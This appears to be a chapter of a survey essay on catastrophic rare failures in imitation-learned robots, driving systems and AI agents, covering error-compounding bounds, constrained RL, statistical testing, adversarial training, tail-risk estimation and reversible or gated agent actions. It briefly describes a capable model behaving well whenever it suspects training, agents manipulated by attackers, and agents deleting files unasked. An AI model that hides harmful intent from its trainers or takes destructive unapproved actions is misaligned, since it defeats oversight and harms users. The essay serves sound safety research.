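A classical bound limits how far an imitator's errors can compound. Suppose that a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and that the policy disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the steps in the expert's own runs. The chance that it departs from the expert at some point in a run is at most Tε. After that, it may be in situations that no recording covers, where it could go wrong at every remaining step and add a cost of up to T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

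Tε × T = T²ε.

This bound predates DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method designed to improve on it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that in some problems the extra cost does grow with T². For 100 steps and a disagreement rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10. It would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

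DAgger collects the situations that are missing from the recordings of the expert. A first policy learns from those recordings and then takes control, while the expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy reaches. The algorithm adds these corrections to the data, retrains the policy on all the data, and repeats. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no harm.

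For DAgger, let ε be the rate of disagreement in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the learner controls the first step and the expert the rest, then that the learner controls the first two steps, and so on until it controls all T. Each change hands over one more decision, which adds at most u, and only if the learner and the expert disagree. The total extra cost is therefore at most

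u × T × ε.

Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy with this guarantee, up to a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

If a car drifts towards the edge of the road and an expert could correct this at a cost of 2, u is 2 and the bound for 100 steps is 0.2. But if the car goes over a cliff at the first step, every later step has a cost of 1 even if the expert takes over. Then u equals T and the bound is T²ε again, so DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain imitation's when a mistake can't be undone.

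Limiting each step's cost to 1 also understates the problem. The argument works for costs of any size. If a single command can destroy $1,000,000 worth of data, u is at least $1,000,000, and the bound for 100 commands is at least $100,000. Neither the expert's corrections nor ordinary recordings include this cost.

### When imitation does better, and when it does worse

The T² bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead analysed how far training with log loss reduces the errors. Let n be the number of recorded runs, R the range of the total reward for a run, and |Π| the number of policies that training can choose from. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

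8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The length of the task does not appear in the bound because the proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The learner and the expert pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is in control. With log-loss training on complete runs, that chance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and a run with a disagreement loses at most R. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse on longer tasks.

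The result assumes that the expert's exact policy is among the candidates. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because otherwise log |Π| grows with the length of the task. If the expert's actions vary, only the weaker square-root guarantee from the first section holds. Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that expert corrections like DAgger's don't improve results in general, even when mistakes are easy to recover from.

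Catastrophic costs weaken this guarantee too. With a cost range of $1,000,000 and only 1,000 candidate policies, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most $1 with 95% confidence would take about 85 million recorded runs.

Imitation is also less exact for robots than for text, because a model can reproduce a recorded word exactly but can't match a steering angle to every decimal place. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this can make imitation much harder. They consider a learner that has only recordings and doesn't know how its actions affect the system. Its policy is smooth and either deterministic or subject to the same random noise everywhere. In some problems, the error in operation exceeds the error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, an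 error that doubled at every step would grow from a millimetre to a metre in ten steps.

This can happen even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the recordings. Each has its own expert, whose actions keep that system stable but would destabilise the other. Any policy that imitates well therefore destabilises one of the systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate either expert poorly. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

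Some common robotics techniques can avoid the problem, such as predicting and carrying out several actions at a time, or using diffusion models, which can represent more complicated distributions of actions. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system may be unstable, no method can rule out exponential growth in the error without interacting with the system or the expert.

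These results support training robots through practice, especially where control is delicate or mistakes are hard to undo. They do not show that practice teaches a robot which mistakes are serious, because that depends on the reward.

### Robots that improve through practice

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model built by Physical Intelligence. This vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. After pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, the model practises on real robots. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and a human operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.

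A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and gives a very low value to attempts it expects to fail. The training procedure compares this network's predictions before and after an action to estimate whether the action helped. It marks the action "positive" or "negative" and trains the policy on all the attempts, good and bad, with these marks as an extra input. In use, the policy always receives the positive mark. This resembles the conditional training that worked best in Korbak and colleagues' experiments on text, except that here the marks reflect the results of actions. The method still uses likelihood training, but much of the data now comes from the robot's own experience.

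Practice roughly halved the failure rate at making espresso and at folding varied laundry, and more than doubled the number of successes per hour. For T-shirts and shorts, one round of 300 attempts raised the success rate above 90%, and after a second round the robots completed 50% more items per hour than before practice. In box assembly, the success rate reached about 90% for both folding and labelling after two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

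These rates count all failures, whether or not they caused damage. A shirt folded with the collar facing down is a failure, and most failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time. The reward subtracts the same large constant for every failure, so running out of time while making coffee counts the same as dropping the machine's metal filter holder. The reward therefore didn't train the robot to reduce harmful failures more than harmless ones. The experiments were also too small to reveal rare accidents. An accident that happens once in 100,000 attempts would have had only about a 2% chance of occurring in the 1,920 practice attempts at box assembly.

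Work on training robot models through practice continued in 2026 with systems such as SOP and RL Token, both of which *VLRLA* (2026) cites.

### Setting a limit on harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the cost of harm separate from the reward for completing the task. With r for the reward at each step, c for the cost and b for the highest acceptable average cost per run, the policy should

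maximise E[ Σ r ] subject to E[ Σ c ] ≤ b.

A common way to do this is to train the policy on r − λc, where λ is the weight on each unit of harm. The algorithm raises λ when the measured average of c is above b and lowers it when the average is below b. The developer therefore chooses how much harm to tolerate, and training finds the weight that keeps average harm near that level.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applied this to a mobile robot in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or find one and fetch it. The homes contained five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that had gone out of view, fragile objects close together, precariously balanced objects, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation counted as 1 toward the limit b, which was 20% of the count reached by a policy trained only to complete the task. Training took 15 million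 steps for each of the two simpler tasks and 25 million for fetching.

The table gives the success rate and the average cost per run.

| Training | Finding | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| Then rewards for success | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| Then rewards minus a penalty for violations | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
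| Then constrained training | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

On the fetching task, rewarding success made the robot more than four times as likely to succeed but also tripled its violations. Constrained training produced slightly more successes with less than a fifth of the violations. The difference in violations was even larger when Zhang and colleagues gave the robots tasks that were almost impossible to complete. The robot rewarded for success kept colliding with things, and its average violation score was 71.7, compared with 14.6 for the imitator and 2.2 for the robot with constrained training.

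Constrained training did not reduce every kind of violation, however. Collisions in corners and with obstacles out of view made up 96% of violations for the robot trained on success, and constrained training reduced both sharply. It also reduced damage to fragile objects. But violations involving dangerous equipment averaged 0.065 per run, compared with 0.020 after training on success alone and 0.218 after imitation. The numbers are small and the increase could be due to chance, but an algorithm that counts every violation as 1 gives a violation involving a hot stove no more weight than a single bump against a wall. Zhang and colleagues weighted violations equally for simplicity, and note that their method could also weight them by severity.

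### Rewards that leave out the damage

A policy that learns from consequences learns only from those that someone measures. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage goes unmeasured when robots are judged by whether they complete the task. They ran existing policies on two standard sets of simulated tasks, one at a table and one in a kitchen, and checked each run against up to eight safety limits. For example, the robot must not press on anything with more than 200 newtons of force, move other objects by more than 5 mm, or tilt a carried object by more than 15° unless the task requires it.

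Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of the table tasks but broke at least one limit in 18–28% of runs. In the kitchen, 38–56% of each policy's successful runs broke a limit. Among five kitchen policies tested under the same conditions, the success rate ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 49% and 52%.

Two of the table policies were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded task success. They were safe in 76.4% and 78.2% of runs, within the 72–82% range of comparable policies trained by imitation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the policies also differ in other ways. But it gives no sign that reinforcement learning makes a robot safer if the reward covers only success.

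Some of these violations may be unavoidable or trivial. In one kitchen task, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, which suggests a problem with the task or the limits. Moving a bowl by 6 mm is also harmless in most kitchens. Fan and colleagues therefore also score how far a run exceeds a limit, so a 500-newton impact counts more than a 201-newton one.

They then used the safety limits for training. They collected 1,600 runs by a policy that nearly always succeeded and built 607 pairs of successful runs from them. Both runs in a pair had the same starting position, but one was safe and the other unsafe, and the policy was trained to prefer the safe one. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, and the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. A reward for success alone could not have taught this preference, because both runs in each pair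 would have received the same reward.

### Learning about disasters without causing them

A more basic objection is that a system has to experience a disaster to learn from it. Outside a simulator, nobody can let a robot injure people until it learns not to. Recordings of past operation are unlikely to help much because they will probably contain very few safety violations, as *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out.

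Simulation is the most direct way to let a robot learn from accidents without real damage. Zhang and colleagues' robot could hit furniture and knock over fragile objects throughout its training. They later ran a trained policy on a physical robot, which avoided obstacles while picking up an object, but this demonstration did not measure accident rates. A robot also learns only about the hazards its simulator contains. When Zhang's team trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its average cost on the object-finding test was 5.0 instead of 1.9. Physical accuracy matters too, and Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator smooths out brief, hard impacts.

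*SafeDojo* (2026) instead uses a learned simulator, a video model that predicts what the robot would see after a series of actions. The policy can train on the predicted safety costs without carrying out the dangerous actions. But such a model may be least accurate for the rare events that matter most, because its training data contains few of them.

Near misses are another source of information. Suppose an accident costing $1,000,000 happens once in 100,000 attempts and always begins with a near miss, which happens once in 100 attempts. One in 1,000 near misses then leads to an accident, so each near miss should count as a cost of $1,000. A thousand attempts would provide about ten near misses to learn from and probably no accident. The developer still has to know which events are near misses and roughly how often they lead to accidents.

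Some accidents happen without such a warning. In Fan and colleagues' tests, objects that were tilted too far or pushed out of place typically stayed that way for dozens of control steps, but excessive forces on the table tasks typically lasted only one step, with little build-up beforehand.

A network can also learn to recognise danger from experience. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a safety critic, which estimates the future probability of failure and gives less weight to failures further ahead. In its simplest form, the critic assigns each situation s a value

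F(s) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise γ E[ F(s′) ],

where s′ is the next situation and γ is slightly below 1. A recorded failure therefore raises the value of the situations that led to it. If a robot drops a glass after gripping it badly, the critic learns to assign a higher risk to a bad grip, and the policy can learn to avoid one without breaking another glass. The critic still needs some failures to learn from, real or simulated.

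Imitation may already supply part of this knowledge. *Act on What You See* found that pretrained vision-language-action models for navigation contain internal signals of future collisions, but that behaviour cloning fails to turn those signals into appropriate actions. If that holds more widely, further training would mainly have to connect what a model has learned about danger to its behaviour, which should take fewer accidents than learning from scratch.

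People can also intervene before an accident, as the operators did in Amin and colleagues' experiments. Their corrections show the policy how to avoid the accident, though someone has to notice the danger in time.

### Rare costs in an average

Constrained training limits only the average cost. An average limit of two violations per run allows two light bumps in every run, but it also allows 2,000 violations in one run out of 1,000 and none in the rest. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, limiting the average also improved the worst runs. No run had a cost above 10, and the highest cost was about 1/35 of the highest after training on success alone. But the violations in these tests were common enough for the algorithm to learn from.

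Rare accidents make the measured average cost unreliable. Suppose the limit is $50 per run, and an accident costing $1,000,000 happens once in 10,000 runs. The true average cost is then $100 per run, twice the limit. But about 90% of batches of 1,000 runs contain no accident. The measured cost of these batches is zero, so the algorithm lowers λ, which makes the policy riskier. A batch with one accident has an average cost of $1,000 per run, and λ rises sharply.

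*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalties on expected total cost often leave some violations or make robots too cautious. Its method trains a safety critic to estimate the region where the robot can operate safely. The policy learns to maximise its reward inside that region and to return to safety when it nears the edge. A vision-language model uses a rubric to score how safe each situation is, so nobody has to label the costs by hand. Across five benchmarks, the average safety cost was 57% lower and the success rate 13 percentage points higher than with SafeVLA.

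The critic's estimates can still be wrong, particularly in situations unlike those in training. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a penalty weighed against reward and provides no explicit way to enforce a limit once the robot is running. It proposes a separate layer that enforces safety constraints during operation, without retraining the model.

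## The case for testing and blocking rare failures separately

A separate safety layer, like the one VLSA proposes for robots, doesn't depend on the policy having learned to act safely. The fifth view follows the same idea, using tests to find rare failures and limits to block any the tests miss. A training average, however it is weighted, is poor evidence of how a model behaves in contexts that almost never come up.

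### Why one failure is different from a low average

In the usual theory of reinforcement learning, an agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each episode and tries to do about as well as the best available policy. Bad episodes early on reduce its total reward only slightly, and the agent learns from them. Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* objects that, without strong statistical assumptions, an agent can't reliably learn from experience alone to avoid an event that must not happen even once. The post therefore judges a learning algorithm separately on the probability that it causes a catastrophe and on the reward it earns if it doesn't, so that a high reward can't offset a catastrophe.

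The proposal depends on a judge that can decide whether a record of observations and actions is catastrophic. There is no time to consult the judge during real operation, but it can judge records from invented situations beforehand. A developer can invent a residential street, let the driving policy act in it and show the judge the result, so the policy can learn about catastrophes before the car first moves.

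The judge should mark a record as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a plausible situation. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that if only outcomes counted, no policy would be safe, because some environment could produce the bad outcome whatever the agent did.

With unlimited access to the judge, the training algorithm could search every possible environment before each real episode for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, add a record of it to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until it found no more. But this search would take exponentially long, so Christiano suggests replacing it with an adversary, a second model that earns +1 for provoking a catastrophe and −1 for failing to. Real operation begins only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. He didn't expect this to work on its own, because the adversary's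 failure is reassuring only if the adversary is at least as good at provoking catastrophes as the real world is.

### How many trials it takes to rule out a failure

The most direct test is to run the system many times and count the failures. If it fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). That chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that an agent destroys a database in fewer than one in ten million commands, the tester needs 30 million commands without an incident, run under deployment conditions.

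Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. The table gives this figure and the figures for two harder targets. All three use 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects a real improvement.

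| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, because the relative uncertainty after x failures is about 1.96/√x. Small improvements are much harder to confirm. For example, showing a death rate 5% below that of human drivers would take 215 billion miles of driving.

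A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove a car safe by test-driving it before release. Fleets have since grown much larger, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026). That total is close to the smallest target for deaths but far below the targets in the billions, and Waymo accumulated those miles while already carrying passengers.

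Serious crashes are still too rare to compare in a single city. Waymo (2026) reports more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, over which human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries. Even zero such crashes would be weak evidence, because human drivers would also have none about 30% of the time. Crashes that set off an airbag are common enough to compare, and Waymo's cars had 94% fewer of them. Using that figure as evidence about deaths requires assuming that the same improvements prevent both.

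The 3/n rule also assumes that the system doesn't change during the test. If a developer retrains the model after 200 million miles, the new version may fail where the old one didn't, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

### Making failures common in a simulator

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by making dangerous situations more common in the test. To correct for this, it weights each failure by the probability of its situation in the real world divided by its probability in the test.

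Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the system being tested crashes in 1% of those cases, or once in ten million trips. A simulator could make the other car cut in on half of all trips. In 20,000 simulated trips, the system would crash about 100 times. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by the simulated frequency, 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.00002/20,000, which is again one in ten million. With 100 crashes, the statistical error is about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need a billion trips for the same precision.

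That 10% does not include errors in the assumptions. If drivers cut in ten times as often as the tester believes, the estimate is ten times too low. The estimate also leaves out crashes that begin in ways the simulator doesn't reproduce.

Testers seldom know in advance which manoeuvres in real traffic are dangerous. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated vehicles around a car to find them. Most moments of a drive are uneventful, so the algorithm discards them and learns only from the critical ones. It tracks how much more likely it has made each manoeuvre so that it can correct the final crash rate. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing, but it still needs a realistic model of how often people drive dangerously.

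### Extrapolating from a language model's worst outputs

A tester can learn more from one run of a language model than from one drive in a car, because the model also assigns probabilities to outputs it didn't produce. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the answer will probably not appear in a test, but the tester may be able to use the model's probabilities to estimate how likely it is.

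*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for predicting behaviour in deployment from a much smaller test. The method estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a given behaviour. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests how the highest of these probabilities should grow with the number of queries. A curve fitted to the test queries with the highest probabilities can therefore predict how many queries with even higher ones will appear in deployment. In experiments on harmful keywords, the method predicted how often queries would exceed probability thresholds that typically no query in a test set of that size would exceed.

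The choice of curve matters a great deal. A log-normal curve, often used for skewed data, moderately underestimated the extreme values but severely underestimated their frequency. To see how this can happen, suppose the share of queries scoring above x is 10^(−x), but the fitted curve gives 10^(−1.3x). The highest score expected among a million queries is 6, and the curve predicts 4.6, which is 23% too low. But for the share of queries scoring above 6, the curve gives 10^(−7.8) instead of 10^(−6), which is too low by a factor of 63.

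Any such forecast also assumes that people will use the deployed model much as the testers did. An attacker who searches for bad prompts will find them sooner than the curve predicts.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied a simpler event, one particular token becoming a small model's top choice on a random input. They could check their estimates because earlier researchers had measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. Parulekar and Liu tested their estimates on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

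Their method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, the numbers inside the network from which it computes its output, and scores each by how close the target token is to being the output. The algorithm discards the activations with the lowest scores, copies the rest, and varies the copies without letting their scores fall below the new minimum. It repeats this until the target token is the output. If each of nine rounds keeps a tenth of the population, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, even though each round only involves a one-in-ten event.

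The method assumes that activations vary in a particular way, and where that assumption was wrong, some estimates were far too low. Another method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 1,000 samples into a million. It treats the parts as independent and usually overestimates the probability, especially for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling over the input text often found no examples of the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero.

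Which of these errors is worse depends on the use. An underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while an overestimate wastes effort on a safe one. Parulekar and Liu therefore propose a score that can penalise the two differently. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p,

multiplied by q^(α−2) so that equally large relative errors count about the same at every level of rarity. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. With α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low both have a penalty of about 3. With α = 2, the penalty is 1.4 for the overestimate and 6.7 for the underestimate, and for errors of a factor of 100 it is 3.6 and 94. Unlike a class-weighted log loss, this is still a proper scoring rule.

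With α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as the competing method on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the competing method did better because overestimates carried little penalty. These models are tiny, and the event being estimated is a single token. Whether an agent wipes a disk depends on a long series of tokens and on the state of a real computer, so estimating that probability is much harder.

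Parulekar and Liu describe a related method from Angell and colleagues (2026) that covers complete answers. It alters a model's activations to make harmful answers common, then uses importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would give them. It needs far fewer samples than ordinary testing, but estimates the rate for only one prompt at a time.

### Searching for failures and training on them

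An estimate doesn't fix failures, so a developer also wants examples of them to train on. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). A language model continued short stories, and the researchers treated any continuation in which someone got hurt as a catastrophe. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, who worked on the project, explains that they left the story generator unchanged and trained a classifier to filter its output. The system generated continuations until the classifier accepted one.

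Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, some of them using a tool that suggested changes to the text, and the researchers trained the classifier on these examples. After this adversarial training, the time needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On ordinary prompts, filtering with the classifier had already reduced the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003% before adversarial training, which didn't reduce it further. Confirming a rate as low as 0.003% by the 3/n rule takes 100,000 continuations without an injury.

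Redwood had hoped for a system in which no one could find a failure, and wrote afterward that it had fallen well short. Random sampling still produced failures, some of them blatant. The experiment shows that adversarial training can make failures harder to find, but someone who searched for an hour would still have found one. Redwood later turned to what it calls AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

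The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives three reasons why adversarial training can fail to remove catastrophic behaviour. Users may try inputs the testers never considered. Attackers may search for failures with more resources than the developer had. And a capable model that intends harm may behave well whenever it suspects it is in training.

The Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an example. Suppose a model acts catastrophically only if 20 internal features are strongly active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. If they are always active together, it is 1%. A useful estimate therefore requires understanding how the features depend on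 one another.

One version of the method passes an approximate distribution of activations through the network layer by layer, using the KL divergence to choose the approximation at each layer. The KL divergence averages over typical inputs, so it brings back the problem with log loss. The Alignment Research Center points out that a feature representing lethality might be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing ordinary activations, so the approximation could leave it out. In the Center's experiments, these methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling. Its longer-term plan, set out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to build an estimator that a model can't fool and then train the model until its estimated rate of catastrophes is acceptably low.

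### Checking each plan before a car follows it

A limit on actions can prevent failures that nobody found in testing. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a separate system in each car checks every path the driving model proposes. The system intervenes if a path would break a traffic law, exceed a physical limit or risk a collision. It uses both fixed constraints and AI.

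A separate checker can make rare failures much easier to test for. Suppose the driving model proposes a deadly path on one trip in a million, and the checker misses one such path in 1,000. If these errors are independent, a deadly path gets through on one trip in a billion. Testing the whole system to that level would take about three billion trips without a failure. Testing the parts separately would take about three million trips for the driving model and 3,000 deadly paths for the checker. A simulator can supply those paths.

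The saving disappears if the driving model and the checker make the same mistakes. For example, glare may hide a cyclist in the data that both use. If the checker misses half of the deadly paths that the driving model actually proposes, one gets through every two million trips, 500 times as often as the calculation suggested. The 3,000 test cases therefore have to resemble the driving model's own mistakes, which are hard to collect because a developer who knew what they were would already have fixed many of them.

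Waymo's two systems are not completely independent. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that one large model, from which Waymo derives the smaller models in the car, both generates paths and provides signals for checking them. The checker may still be effective, but multiplying the two error rates won't reliably give the chance that both systems fail. Neither article reports how often the checker intervenes or what it misses, and the crash statistics describe the car as a whole.

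### Making mistakes reversible

Unlike a car collision, a software agent's action can often be undone. Suppose the agent that might delete a live storage volume, at a cost of $1,000,000, uses a provider that keeps deleted volumes for 30 days. If the owner notices 99% of wrong deletions in that time and restoring a volume costs $500, a wrong deletion has an expected cost of about $10,500. Asking the owner first costs $5, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the volume is live is above about 0.05%, instead of 0.0005% without recovery. The agent's predictions therefore don't need to be as accurate, and the operator needs about 4,800 checked volumes instead of 460,000 to certify the threshold with 90% confidence, as in the section on decisions.

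*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a Linux file system that makes an agent's changes reversible in this way. The agent works as if its changes had taken effect, but the real files stay the same until the user approves the result. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files it created, changed or deleted, and it can return to an earlier state. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

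A test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. With YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes in the other three, but the user could still reject them. In one of these, a script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be a normal part of deployment. Without YoloFS, the agent caused the damage in ten tasks and asked the user first in one.

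The test projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. In a large project, where one command can change hundreds of files, both the agent and the user may overlook a missing one. YoloFS also covers only files, so it can't recall an email or a payment.

For such actions, a gate can check in advance whether they can be undone. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person first writes down which tools reverse which others, under what conditions and at what loss. When an agent is about to change something, the gate looks for a series of tool calls that would restore the previous state. It scores each step between 0 and 1 and blocks the action if the lowest score is below 0.8.

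Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but the best model's reward fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and another model's reward on the shop tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These rewards show how the gate affected the agent's ability to complete its tasks, but not how much harm it prevented. Part of the problem is that customers sometimes want an irreversible action, and the gate's score does not depend on whether they asked for it.

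Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose asking a person for approval instead of blocking an action. They sort actions into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can undo, such as sending information to outsiders. They applied this system to 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, an attacker had successfully manipulated the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The system would have asked for approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. It would have caught the other 11 only because it treats retrieving a web page as a possible leak.

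The classes are uncertain. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and most of the rest were stricter. Undoing an action can also cause damage. In their experiments, restoring the saved copy of a file erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's change.

### Too many requests for approval

Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have required approval about 1.57 times per harmless run, so a person supervising 200 such runs a day would get more than 300 requests. If one request in 10,000 concerned a real disaster, such a request would arrive about once a month, after thousands that were safe to approve.

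People stop reading approval requests under these conditions. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 80 of them automatic approval was one of the causes. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what it will delete.

Asking the user to approve effects instead of commands reduces the number of requests. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS prompted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with about the same success rate. YoloFS lets the agent work freely inside the project, where the user can undo everything, and requires approval only for access to other files. This approach is also harder to get around. A filter that blocks a particular delete command fails if the agent deletes the file with a line of Python, but a file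 system intercepts the deletion either way.

### Harms that nobody listed

Every method in this section needs a description of what counts as a failure. Redwood's classifier looked only for injuries, so it would have accepted a story about a ruined bank. Waymo's checker needs defined limits, and POLAR depends on a hand-written list of tools. The Alignment Research Center assumes a catastrophe detector but says it doesn't yet know how to build one.

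Designers can reduce this dependence by restricting whatever they haven't examined. Waghmare and Sufi's gate puts every unrecognised tool in the strictest class, and YoloFS holds back every change to a file, whether or not anyone thought it could be harmful. Removing access is simpler still, since an agent without the password to the live database can't wipe it through a command nobody anticipated. Each of these restrictions also stops some legitimate work. For example, an agent that has to repair the live database needs the password.

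## Do more data and larger models remove rare errors?

The remedies so far are needed only if a model trained on likelihood will keep making some catastrophic errors. If more data and larger models removed those errors, it would hardly matter that log loss doesn't account for the harm they do. Whether scale can remove them depends on how fast error rates fall as data and models grow, and on whether rare errors decline as fast as common ones.

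Scaling laws describe how fast errors fall. Many are power laws, in which the error is proportional to D^(−α), where D is the amount of training data. Dividing the error by k requires k^(1/α) times as much data. A hundredfold reduction therefore requires 10,000 times the data if α is 0.5, and 100 million times if α is 0.25. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the log loss of language models follows power laws in model size, data and computing power. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

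### Waymo's evidence for scale

The best evidence for optimism about driving comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on nearly 500,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. From five seconds of history, the models predicted how vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians would move over the next 11 seconds. Each movement was a token, so training used log loss, as in a language model.

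The loss fell as a power law in computing power. For the best results, model size had to grow as the 0.63 power of computing power and the number of examples as the 0.44 power. With ten times the computing power, a developer should use a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide computing power between model size and examples, and don't measure how fast errors fall.

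Baniodeh and colleagues also had the models drive in a simulator, and the number of failures fell as training grew. This result is important because some other studies found that better predictions did not lead to better simulated driving. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* concludes that more data and computing power can improve real-world driving.

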